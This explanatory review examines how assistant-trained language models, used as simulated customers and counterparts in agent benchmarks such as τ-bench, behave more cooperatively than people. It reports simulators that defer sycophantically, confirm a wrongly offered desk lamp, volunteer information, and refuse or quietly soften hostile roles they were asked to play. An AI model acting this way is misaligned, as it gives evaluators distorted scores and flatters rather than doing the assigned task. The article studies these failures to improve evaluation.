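# Excess cooperativeness in language models that simulate users, opponents and attackers

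## Simulated counterparts and the assistant training behind them

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Companies build these models into systems that hold conversations, such as customer-service agents, tutors and coding assistants. To find out how well such a system works, its developers have to observe it interacting with someone. In many evaluations, a second language model fills that role, playing a customer, an opponent in a negotiation, a therapy client or an attacker. A model in this role is a simulator. The tested system is the model or agent whose performance or safety the evaluation is meant to measure.

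Most simulators are ordinary AI assistants instructed to play a user, opponent or attacker. Their developers trained them to be helpful, polite and harmless, which may make them easier to deal with than a real customer or attacker. A simulator is over-cooperative if it is more accommodating, forthcoming or polite than the people or opponents it stands in for. A system tested with such a simulator can earn a score that it would not earn with people.

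### Why a language model plays the other party

A fixed list of questions is enough to test a system that answers once and stops, but not one that asks questions back, because what the user should write next then depends on what the system has just written.

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) describes three older evaluation methods and the drawbacks of each. A test collection, a fixed set of queries with known good answers, gives repeatable results but cannot react to the system. A user study brings in real people under controlled conditions, but it is expensive and nobody can repeat it exactly, since even the same person behaves differently the second time. Online evaluation observes many users of a live service, but it offers little control over who they are and cannot cover an unreleased system.

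A simulated user can repeat the same task with any number of systems. Balog and Zhai define the simulator as a function π that takes a state (T, U, S, H) and returns an action, where T is the task, U is information about the user, S is the system and H is the interaction history. Given the same task, system and history as a person, an over-cooperative simulator returns a more convenient action than the person would.

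Cost is another reason to simulate users. In *τ-bench*, a set of customer-service tests run with 2024 models, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) paid about $0.23 per retail task for the simulated customer and $0.38 for the agent. At those prices, they could run every retail task more than 40 times with one agent to find badly written tasks. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, give the same reasons for simulating the users of agents that build web apps and games: recruiting people for every evaluation is expensive, and the comparisons are hard to repeat.

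### One evaluation, step by step

τ-bench, the benchmark that Yao and colleagues built, has a simple loop that many later evaluations resemble. An agent serves the customers of an invented shop or airline.

Before the conversation starts, the agent gets a policy document and tools, which are small programs for reading and changing the company's database. The simulator (a 2023 version of GPT-4 in the original benchmark) gets a role description that the agent never sees. In one description, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she will take whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

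The simulator opens with a request, and then it and the agent take turns. The agent may call tools between its messages, but the simulator receives only the messages. Each customer message depends on the role description and the conversation so far. The episode ends when the simulator produces a stop marker. The agent has at most 30 actions to finish.

A program then computes the reward:

r = r_action × r_output

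Each factor is either 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database matches the single correct one. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the information the task requires, which for Mei Davis means the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues revised each role description until they were satisfied that it allowed only one correct outcome.

This scoring needs no human judge, but it leaves the customer's side of the conversation to the simulator. The role description specifies what Mei Davis wants, but not how much she reveals in her first message or whether she notices a mistake and objects to it. These choices affect the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer, and the success rate changed by up to nine percentage points.

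### Base models and assistant training

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a language model becomes an assistant. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text in books, articles, code and web forums. Predicting a forum quarrel well requires some representation of the people quarrelling, so a base model can continue a rude or evasive person's lines as readily as a kind person's.

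Developers then carry out assistant training, in which they format text as a dialogue between a human and an assistant and adjust the model to make the assistant's replies more helpful, more accurate and less harmful. This often begins with example replies for the model to imitate. A later stage may use pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other, commonly with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers, may follow.

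Nguyen (2026) points out in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* that the standard training procedure computes the error only on the assistant's words and uses the user's words as context. This directly corrects how the model replies as an assistant, but not how it writes as a customer.

A developer who needs a simulated customer usually takes a finished assistant and describes the customer in its instructions. The model then receives the tested agent's messages as user turns and writes the customer's lines as assistant turns. A simulator prompted this way brings an assistant's habits to the role of a user, where they are wrong. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) note in *Flipping the Dialogue* that developers optimise assistants to give exhaustive, well-structured replies, whereas people leave things out, phrase requests in confusing ways and reveal what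 they want over several messages.

Naous and colleagues also tested how well models stay in the user role. A simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the other side replied that it did not know and asked the user for the answer. Across 2,000 such conversations per model, four prompted assistants answered the question in roughly 20–60% of cases. This is role drift, a simulator's return to assistant-like behaviour during a conversation. The test has no human baseline, and some people would also offer a guess if asked, so the figures probably overstate the problem somewhat.

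A model can also write the user's turn directly. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) gave 11 models a question and an answer and had them continue as the user. When the models chose the most probable wording at each step, they rarely reacted to the answer in a real way. Five of the eight models in the Qwen3.5 family never did so on a set of school mathematics problems, although the largest model in the family solved 96.8% of those problems. Many outputs repeated the original question or carried on as the assistant. More random sampling raised the rate of real reactions for one mid-sized model from 0% to 22%. These results show that skill at answering questions does not bring skill at responding as a user. The models had no role description, so the experiment does not measure how well they would play a described customer.

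### Four routes to an easy counterpart

A simulator can be too easy because it concedes, for example by accepting a poor offer, dropping a complaint or letting the other side change the subject. Naous and colleagues tested assistants prompted to play the user. When the other side responded to a question by suggesting a different topic, the assistants kept to their original question in 55–89% of conversations. The researchers suspect that the lapses come from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the other party at the expense of accuracy or its assigned goal, but they did not test that explanation separately.

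A simulated counterpart can also volunteer clear and complete information. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a simulated customer who opens with a full name, email address, order number and purchase date with a real one who asks for help with a return and gives a first name. With the simulated customer, the agent doesn't have to work out what information it still needs.

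Some roles require a model to threaten, lie or try to provoke dangerous behaviour, which assistant training teaches it to refuse. A simulator may refuse such a role openly or play a milder version of it. The milder version is harder to spot because the conversation continues and the evaluation still produces a score.

Finally, the simulator may lack the skill to play the part. A model may be willing to bargain hard but do it badly, or it may lose track of what its character wants. This does not always make the tested system's task easier, since a confused customer can be hard to serve.

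Assistant training could plausibly produce the conceding, volunteering and refusing, because each resembles something that developers reward in an assistant. Lack of skill does not need this explanation, since a base model can also lack skill. If a simulator loses every argument, that alone does not show that assistant training is the cause.

### What an easy counterpart does to a score

The following example is invented. An agent succeeds 90% of the time when the customer states everything at once, and 50% of the time when the customer withholds details. Simulated customers withhold details in 10% of conversations and real customers in 60%.

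With simulated customers, the measured success rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%.

With real customers, the true rate is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%.

The error is the difference in how often the two groups withhold details (50 percentage points) multiplied by how much withholding hurts the agent (40 percentage points), which gives 20 percentage points. An agent that handled both sorts of customer equally well would show no error at all. This means that over-cooperation can change the order of two agents as well as their scores. Suppose a second agent, also invented, is slower to impress but good at asking for what it needs:

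| | Told everything at once | Details withheld | Score with simulated customers | Score with real customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 50% | 86% | 66% |
| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A company relying on the simulated customers would choose Agent A, and its real customers would be worse off.

An overly cooperative simulated user can also lower an agent's score. In one τ-bench conversation that Yao and colleagues print in full, the customer wants to exchange a desk lamp of medium brightness for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter. The agent offers two lamps with AC adapters, one of medium brightness and one of low, and says both match the request. The simulated customer picks the medium one and confirms the exchange. The database now holds the wrong lamp, so the program records a failure. The agent did make a mistake, but a customer who read the two descriptions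 would have chosen the dimmer lamp, and the agent would have passed.

Yao and colleagues count this as an agent error and also list it among the limits of the simulator, which authorised the lamp without checking its features. They note that real customers also vary in care and skill. The transcript alone does not show whether the simulator was being agreeable or failed to compare two lines of text.

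The direction of the bias depends partly on how success is scored. A simulated customer who accepts a wrong suggestion can lower the score when a program checks the final state, but raises it when the customer's own approval counts as success. Ordinary checks of simulator quality may not catch the problem. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, including stating all requirements at the start and approving broken work. The evaluation methods of four earlier studies detected at most six of the ten, and some of their combined scores were even higher for simulators told to accept broken work.

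### Separating the effect from its cause

Comparing simulators with people can show, for example, that simulated customers complain less, but not why. The cause may be assistant training, poor role-playing, or instructions that present every detail in a neat paragraph. Testing whether assistant training is the cause requires comparing models that differ in that training and in as little else as possible.

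Nguyen ran a test of this kind with an unfinished message in the user's turn. The user explains that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks they request, one harmless and one harmful, and the text stops just before the result. The message favours neither side of the coin, so a neutral predictor should give each a probability of one half. Nguyen paired each of 10 harmless tasks with each of 10 harmful ones, and varied their order and the side of the coin assigned to each, to make 400 items. The bias is the average probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one.

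Base models showed almost no bias in the coin flip. After assistant training, most models favoured the harmless task. The bias was 0.078 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.662 for Qwen 2.5 14B, or probabilities of about 54% and 83% for the harmless outcome. One small model, Gemma 3 4B, slightly favoured the other outcome, and Nguyen has no explanation for this.

Nguyen could also see when the bias arose, because the developers of the open OLMo models publish versions from each stage of training. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias was flat through the imitation stage and jumped at DPO, which used pairs of ranked chat replies. The bias did not appear in a sister model whose DPO pairs were ranked by quality of reasoning. The content of the preference training therefore seems to matter more than the method.

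If the model had simply learned from its training data what users ask for, safety training should have made harmful requests look more likely, because it shows the model harmful requests followed by refusals. Further training on bad advice also supports Nguyen's reading. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on risky financial advice had a bias of −0.17, towards the harmful task, although the user messages in that training were ordinary requests.

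This is good evidence that assistant training can alter what a model predicts a user will say, even in turns that the training never scored. It is most relevant to models' refusal to play hostile roles. A tilted coin is weak evidence of whether a simulated customer will accept a bad refund or give an order number too early, so those behaviours need to be compared separately before and after training.

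Some helpful traits may not come from assistant training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that a direction of internal activity marking assistant-like characters looks very similar in base models, which have not had this training. In those models, it is already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches.

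## Simulated users compared with people on the same tasks

Researchers measure over-cooperation directly by giving people and simulators the same tasks with the same agent and comparing the results, mostly in customer service and online shopping. In the study that covered the most simulators, the majority made the agent look more successful than it was with people, by up to 14 percentage points. But some simulators make an agent look worse than it is, and a single simulator can make some tasks too easy for the agent and others too hard.

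### People in the customer's role

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Participants read a customer's role description, chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and typed a stop command when they thought the task was over. They then filled in a survey about the agent. Each of three separate groups covered all 165 airline and retail tasks, which produced 495 conversations in total.

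The researchers then had 31 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 3.1 Pro, play the same customers with the same agent. Four were small models that their developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human. The rest were general-purpose models.

A program compared the customers' messages on four dimensions, mostly by matching words and patterns:

- Communication style (D1) covers the length of messages, politeness, repetition and punctuation.
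- Information pattern (D2) covers how many names, order numbers and other details the customer gives, and how early.
- Clarification (D3) covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty.
- Error reaction (D4) covers emotional language, accusations and changes of strategy, such as offering an email address when an order number has not worked.

GPT-4o was a fairly typical simulator, and it differed from people on several of these measures:

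| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a politeness word | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer has to return an air purifier. The human participant typed a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, then an account name when the lookup failed, and later said they didn't know which order it was. The participant sent eight messages in all. GPT-4o, playing the customer, sent three. It gave the same facts in full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method together, and thanked the agent.

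### From word counts to a single score

To compare a simulator with people on one measure m, Zhou and colleagues use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice_m = 2 × min(M_m, H_m) / (M_m + H_m) × 100

M_m is the simulator's figure and H_m is the figure for people. Identical figures score 100. GPT-4o's politeness scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. A simulator that used politeness words in only 4.8% of its messages would also score 48, so the coefficient shows how far a simulator is from people, but not whether it is above or below them. Each dimension's score is the average over all its measures.

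The next component compares the agent's success rates. The researchers sort the tasks into five bins of difficulty, using the agent's average success with all the simulators, and calculate an expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (|S_b| / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

Here |S_b| is the number of tasks in bin b, N is the total number of tasks, and the two p terms are the agent's success rates in that bin with the simulator and with people. An ECE of 0.10 means the two rates differ by 10 percentage points on average. ECE also ignores direction, so a simulator that raises the agent's success rate by 10 points gets the same result as one that lowers it by 10 points.

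The last component compares survey answers. A language model and the participants rate the same conversations, and the researchers rescale all ratings to run from 0 to 1. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the disagreement, and the component, called Eval, is (1 − MAE) × 100. The User-Sim Index (USI) is the average of all six components:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval) / 6

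The highest-scoring simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model. The column for people shows how closely the three groups of participants resemble one another on these measures.

| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern (D2) | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification (D3) | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Error reaction (D4) | 87.6 | 93.5 |
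| Success rates, (1 − ECE) × 100 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings (Eval) | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Sum | 456.2 | 556.1 |
| USI (sum divided by 6) | 76.0 | 92.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 is 42 points behind people on style but only 4 behind on success rates. Some of the style measures, such as how often a message contains a long dash, have little to do with how hard a customer is to serve, so a low USI alone does not mean that a simulator distorts the agent's score.

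### Higher success and kinder ratings

The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%, an overestimate of 14.2 percentage points. It did worse with all four of the specially fine-tuned simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following a complicated role description.

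Zhou and colleagues argue that the simulators create an "easy mode" by giving full information early, staying polite and going along with the agent's errors. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary these behaviours separately to see which raised the score. Simulators that resemble people more closely in manner are also not always more accurate about success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 26.4 on style and 60.3 on the USI, yet its ECE of 0.081 was the same as that between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a much better USI of 73.5 but a worse ECE of 0.172.

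The errors in the ratings are more one-sided. The researchers looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose overall agreement with participants was near the average for the simulators. It rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than the participants did on a three-option scale, a difference of 55% of the scale's range. Its ratings of willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher than theirs on a five-option scale. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly stricter, by 0.15 points. An evaluation that used the simulated customer's opinion of the service as its score would therefore overrate the agent.

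τ-bench's own pass mark is also a poor guide to what customers think. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the scoring program failed. They considered it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that the program passed. The figure of 63.6% is a fair basis for comparing people with simulators under one rule, but it does not mean that 63.6% of participants got what they wanted.

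### More capable models are not reliably closer to people

Zhou and colleagues compared each simulator's USI with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Better-rated models tended to be better simulators only among OpenAI's GPT models, where GPT-3.5 Turbo had a USI of 62.1 and GPT-5.1 had 73.5. Google's models showed the opposite trend, from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. The order of five simulators stayed largely the same when the researchers retested them with a different agent. They also gave one simulator a prompt describing the human behaviour they had found, which lowered its USI.

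The participants were playing a part, and someone who does not own the air purifier has little reason to get angry about it. The researchers also used a model to check the quality of the role-play and kept only the conversations that passed, which probably removed some of the most careless or uncooperative participants. For both reasons, real customers could differ from simulators more than these participants did.

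Word matching is also imprecise. The error-reaction measures count words expressing frustration anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The style findings have some independent support from a separate classifier, which judged 70% of the default simulator's messages to be formal, compared with 52% of people's. Other researchers have found faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring, which may affect the absolute success rates, although people and simulators faced the same faulty tasks.

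Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults and tried four evaluation methods for detecting them. The method they adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* did worst and detected none, which is a further reason for caution.

### Tasks that a simulator makes look too hard

Seshadri and colleagues had also run τ-bench with people as the customers, using an older model and a wider range of participants. GPT-4o was both the agent and the simulated customer. The researchers first ran each retail task five times with the simulator, which gave each task a success rate of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. They picked three tasks at each level, 18 in all, and gave each participant four.

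The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the United States, the researchers recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands, with about 40 people in most groups. They removed names and personality traits from the role descriptions and asked participants to talk as they normally would.

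Picking equal numbers of tasks at each level fixed the simulated success rate at 50%. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, so on average the simulator was about five points too easy. That average combines much larger errors in both directions:

| US participants | Success with people | Success with the simulator | Simulator's error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants and tasks | 45.2% | 50% | +4.8 |
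| Tasks at the 0% level | 30.8% | 0% | −30.8 |
| Tasks at the 60% level | 39.0% | 60% | +21.0 |
| Standard American English, all tasks | 50.6% | 50% | −0.6 |
| African American Vernacular English, all tasks | 39.4% | 50% | +10.6 |

On the tasks where the agent always failed with the simulator, it succeeded in almost a third of its conversations with people. A simulator that was simply too easy would not produce this result. Some of the gap is probably chance, though. An agent with a true success rate of 30% would fail all five runs of a task about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and the researchers selected these tasks because all five runs had failed. The agent would probably succeed at least occasionally in a new set of simulated runs.

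The same kind of chance is less likely to explain the overestimate at the 60% level. The agent averaged 67.8% over all 115 retail tasks with this simulator, so more runs would be more likely to raise its average on the 60% tasks than to lower it, which would widen the gap from the 39.0% with people. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could account for much of the difference.

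Switching between simulators changed scores about as much as switching from people to GPT-4o. On the full set of retail tasks, scores ranged from 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers could not tell whether the newer model was a more capable customer or had seen the tasks in its training data.

### Easier for whom?

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulator's average estimate of the agent's success was almost exactly right, partly because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Its mean absolute error across difficulty levels was 11.7 points. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the mean absolute error was 20.3 points, and the simulator overestimated the agent's overall success by more than ten points. The difference in success between the two groups remained after the researchers controlled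 for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They recruited by race and dialect together, so they could not separate the effects of race from those of dialect.

The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over. In that age range, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with Standard American English speakers and 33.4% with the other group, which had only 22 people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences were not statistically significant. In these three countries, the simulator consistently overestimated success on the easiest tasks.

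Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to decide who was at fault. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of failures and the customer alone for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent for 24.5% and the customer for 62.2%. The human participants misunderstood their instructions or carried out only part of them, while the simulator followed its instructions more precisely.

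People may have been harder to serve in both τ-bench studies partly because paid participants misread a sheet of instructions, and not only because they were less cooperative. Real customers know what they want to return without a sheet, although they too can be vague or change their minds. So the studies may overstate how much more careless real customers are about the goal than simulators, and understate how much angrier they get when things go wrong.

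The simulator was more polite than people, using politeness words in 39.2% of its messages against their 19.9%, and it asked questions roughly twice as often. Its messages were about as long as people's, averaging 13.4 words against about 11 to 15 for different groups of people. In other settings, the difference in length is large. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing a user of a conversational search system wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Its searches almost never retrieved the same passages as a real user's.

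### A shopping assistant designed to annoy

The τ-bench studies did not control when the agent made mistakes. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google (2026) controlled the agent's quality by building two versions of an assistant that recommends clothes. The good one was helpful and had a strong search system. The bad one misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant trivia and searched with only part of the information about each item.

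The researchers paid 897 people to shop with these assistants and assigned each task at random, with 80% going to the good one. This produced 4,146 conversations. After each one, participants reviewed it turn by turn and recorded how they had felt. Their average frustration rating was 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one, while their satisfaction was 0.23 and 0.38, respectively. They also accepted fewer recommendations from the bad assistant, but that difference was not statistically significant.

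The frustration ratings were low even with an assistant designed to be unhelpful. The researchers had told participants that they were testing a prototype that might not work well, which may have made them more forgiving than ordinary shoppers. To pass this test, a simulator has to react worse to the bad assistant than to the good one, by roughly as much as people do, but it does not have to show strong frustration.

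Meshi and colleagues tested three simulators based on Google's Gemini models and ran 300 conversations between each simulator and each assistant. The first simulator used only a prompt, with instructions to be brief and to quit if it felt too annoyed. The second received three similar human conversations as examples at every turn, and the third was fine-tuned on human conversations.

The prompted simulator adapted least to the bad assistant. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a Google Research article also titled *ConvApparel*, describe it as unnaturally polite and patient. The simulators that had learned from human conversations became more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, even when all their human examples came from conversations with the good assistant. This suggests that a model can react more realistically if it has evidence of how shoppers behave, and that the prompted simulator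 did not fail simply because it lacked the ability.

Meshi and Goldman find it unsurprising that models trained to be helpful assistants do badly at playing imperfect, easily frustrated people. This explanation fits the result, but the experiment does not test it because it includes no comparison with base models.

The measure of frustration is also weaker for simulators than for people. A simulator has no self-reported experience to compare with a participant's, so the researchers had another model judge the text. On the human conversations, this judge ranked the assistants in the right order but exaggerated the difference between them. It agreed only modestly with participants' own frustration ratings, with a Kendall's τ of 0.168 (1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones). Human raters who read the conversations did no better, at 0.12, apparently because much of a shopper's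 frustration doesn't show in the text.

All three simulators were easy to distinguish from people. A classifier trained on human and simulated conversations told them apart with 99% accuracy, and a simple one that used only words and pairs of words reached 92%. The simulators still differed in how they responded to a bad assistant, so how human a simulator sounds and how it responds to poor service need separate checks.

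### Customers who were spending their own money

In all of these studies, researchers told the participants what to shop for or what to ask. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used conversations in which people had a decision of their own to make. Parents in China talked to an AI sales agent for a service that finds partners for adult children. Of the 2,790 conversations in the full set, 793 ended in a verified payment.

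Chen took 374 of these conversations and stopped each at up to three points. At each point, a simulator received a profile of the parent and the conversation so far, then wrote the parent's next message. A language model labelled the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying. Both messages followed the same conversation, so earlier differences in behaviour could not affect the comparison.

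Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The share of messages that showed the parent considering a purchase was 21.9% for real parents and 40.1% for simulated ones, while the share that showed a decision to buy was 4.3% for both. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated parent asked about the price.

Chen concludes that simulators reproduce the eventual buyers almost exactly. They do match the buyers' average closeness to buying, but they match the individual stages less closely. Messages that showed the buyer considering a purchase made up 33.7% of real buyers' messages and 46.6% of simulated buyers' messages. Simulators overstated interest even more among non-buyers.

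The difference was especially large after a sales pitch. Real parents considered buying in 45.3% of their next messages, and simulated parents in 75.2%. Someone who used the simulator to choose between sales tactics would overrate pitching. The overall result was similar with a DeepSeek model as the simulator, and with one as the judge.

This is better evidence than role-play that simulators miss people's reluctance, because the parents could lose real money and were free to leave. But it comes from one service in one country, and no person checked the labels. Chen also tested single messages rather than whole conversations, so the result does not show how much simulated users would inflate a sales agent's success rate.

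### Newer models as customers

Later comparisons make a uniform bias look even less likely. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) took 483 of the human conversations collected by Zhou, Sun and colleagues and had newer models attempt the same tasks with the same type of agent. With human customers, the success rate averaged 61% across the airline and retail tasks. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer and no added personality, it was 70%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite it was 40%, an underestimate of 21 points, and Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller model, gave the same result.

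A simulator can make an agent fail more often than people do, as Gemini's did, without exposing the problems that people would. Kantharuban and Mueller sorted the agent's failures by type and compared how often each type occurred with simulated customers and with people. About 35% of the failures with the Gemini simulator would have had to be of a different type to match the mix with people, compared with 24% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

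Making the simulator sound more human could also make the score less accurate. Kantharuban and Mueller tried PPol, a method that writes personalities for simulated users, with GPT-5.4 Mini. A judge then found it much harder to tell the simulated customers from people, but the agent's success rate fell from 70% to 39%. The rate with people was 61%, so a 9-point overestimate became a 22-point underestimate.

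Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested six simulators on 351 real sessions and also found that the simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the original users. A simulator that behaves unrealistically may therefore still be useful to a company that only wants to know which of two agents is better.

The effect of changing the simulator varied between two other benchmarks. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), an agent based on GPT-4.1 passed between 26.7% and 40.0% of 60 tasks, a difference of eight tasks, depending on which of four models played the user. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the scores of an agent based on GPT-5.5 had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across simulators. The simulated user in *AppWorld-UL* supplies information when the agent asks for help, which probably leaves less room for personality to affect the result. The developers read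 312 of its replies and judged four to be wrong. Neither benchmark shows which simulator was closest to people's results, because people did not attempt the tasks.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tests the newest models in these comparisons. It uses WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Huang found points where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, then had simulators write the user's next message. Another model judged whether each message pushed back, by disputing what the assistant had said, doubting it or insisting on the user's own position. The table includes only cases in which the user replied.

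| Simulator | After a challenge: people | After a challenge: simulator | After an endorsement: people | After an endorsement: simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.5% | 27.1% | 8.2% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.7% | 33.8% | 7.9% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.4% | 50.0% | 9.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.2% | 43.4% | 9.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.2% | 13.5% | 9.4% | 7.1% |

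Four of the five simulators pushed back more often than people did, and the oldest, Claude Haiku 4.5, pushed back less often. This is evidence against the idea that simulators always give in.

However, people mostly pushed back when the assistant disagreed with them, while GPT-6 Luna mostly pushed back when the assistant was wrong. After a challenge, GPT-6 Luna pushed back 21.1% of the time if a judge considered the assistant's position correct and 48.8% if not, compared with 19.3% and 23.8% for people. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, whereas the simulator, playing that user, explained why it was mistaken.

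A user like this is demanding but also helps the agent by pointing out errors it can then correct, unlike the τ-bench customer who accepted the wrong desk lamp. Frequent pushback could therefore raise a system's score, though Huang did not measure scores.

Huang's judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the simulators, and the three Claude models were tested on only 200 conversations. The study selected unusually clear challenges, so its percentages do not describe ordinary conversations. People can also express disagreement by not replying. Real users were slightly more likely to stop replying after a challenge than after an endorsement, while the simulators rarely stopped at all.

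## Role-play tests with heroes and villains

Customer-service comparisons measure how much a simulator differs from a person, but they seldom show which human qualities it reproduces badly. Role-play tests measure how faithfully the same model plays many characters, from selfless to malicious. Models play good characters better than bad ones. Quality drops most when characters become selfish, and making them malicious makes little further difference. This matters for simulators because few customers are malicious, but most look after their own interests.

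### Four moral levels, one kind of prompt

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, introduced a benchmark called Moral RolePlay. They started with CoSER, a collection of scenes and characters from novels, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro label each character's personality traits and moral level:

- Level 1, moral paragons, are virtuous and altruistic, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*.
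- Level 2, flawed but good, are well-meaning people with faults or questionable methods.
- Level 3, egoists, are self-serving and manipulative, but not necessarily malevolent.
- Level 4, villains, actively try to harm others or cause chaos, like the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon.

The test set has 800 characters, 200 at each level, in 325 scenes. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert actor, describes the character and the scene, and asks it to stay in character throughout. A judge model then lists every inconsistency with the character's description and gives each a severity from 1 to 5. The score is:

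S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × D_m + 0.15 × T

D is the sum of the severities, D_m is the largest single severity, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances to make a mistake in a longer role.

Suppose a model plays a secretive moneylender who speaks six times. The moneylender tells a rival how much cash is in the house (severity 3) and apologises for the interest rate (severity 1). D is 4, D_m is 3 and T is 6, so the score is 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6. Without the apology, the score would be 4.1.

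### The drop at self-interest

The table gives the average score across models, and the number of characters out of 200 with each of three traits.

| Moral level | Average score | Manipulative | Selfish | Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | 3.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Flawed but good | 3.14 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 3. Egoists | 2.71 | 135 | 100 | 41 |
| 4. Villains | 2.62 | 154 | 60 | 181 |

The score falls by 0.43 from Level 2 to Level 3 (egoists), but by only 0.09 from Level 3 to Level 4 (villains). Manipulative and selfish characters first become common at Level 3, while most of the cruel ones are at Level 4. Models therefore seem to have more trouble playing scheming and selfish characters than cruel ones.

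A difference of 0.43 is not large, since one extra fault of the lowest severity lowers a score by 0.5 points. Part of the gap could also come from egoists speaking less often, because the score includes a bonus for turns. With the same faults, a character who spoke three fewer times would score 0.45 lower.

Telling the model that it was the character, rather than that it was playing the character, changed the average at each level by at most 0.06. Yi and colleagues also compared seven models with and without reasoning before they answered. Reasoning changed the averages by at most 0.05. It raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score for villains from 2.71 to 2.82 and lowered GLM-4.5's from 2.69 to 2.55. These differences are too small and mixed to support Yi and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning may make models too cautious for such roles.

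### Shouting in place of scheming

Among the villains' negative traits, the judge penalised hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness most heavily. Yi and colleagues argue that these traits conflict with training that rewards honesty and helpfulness. Their figures only partly support this explanation. It is not obvious why assistant training would discourage loyalty, yet the average penalty was 3.74 for loyal villains and 3.43 for loyal paragons, about the same as the 3.42 for manipulative egoists.

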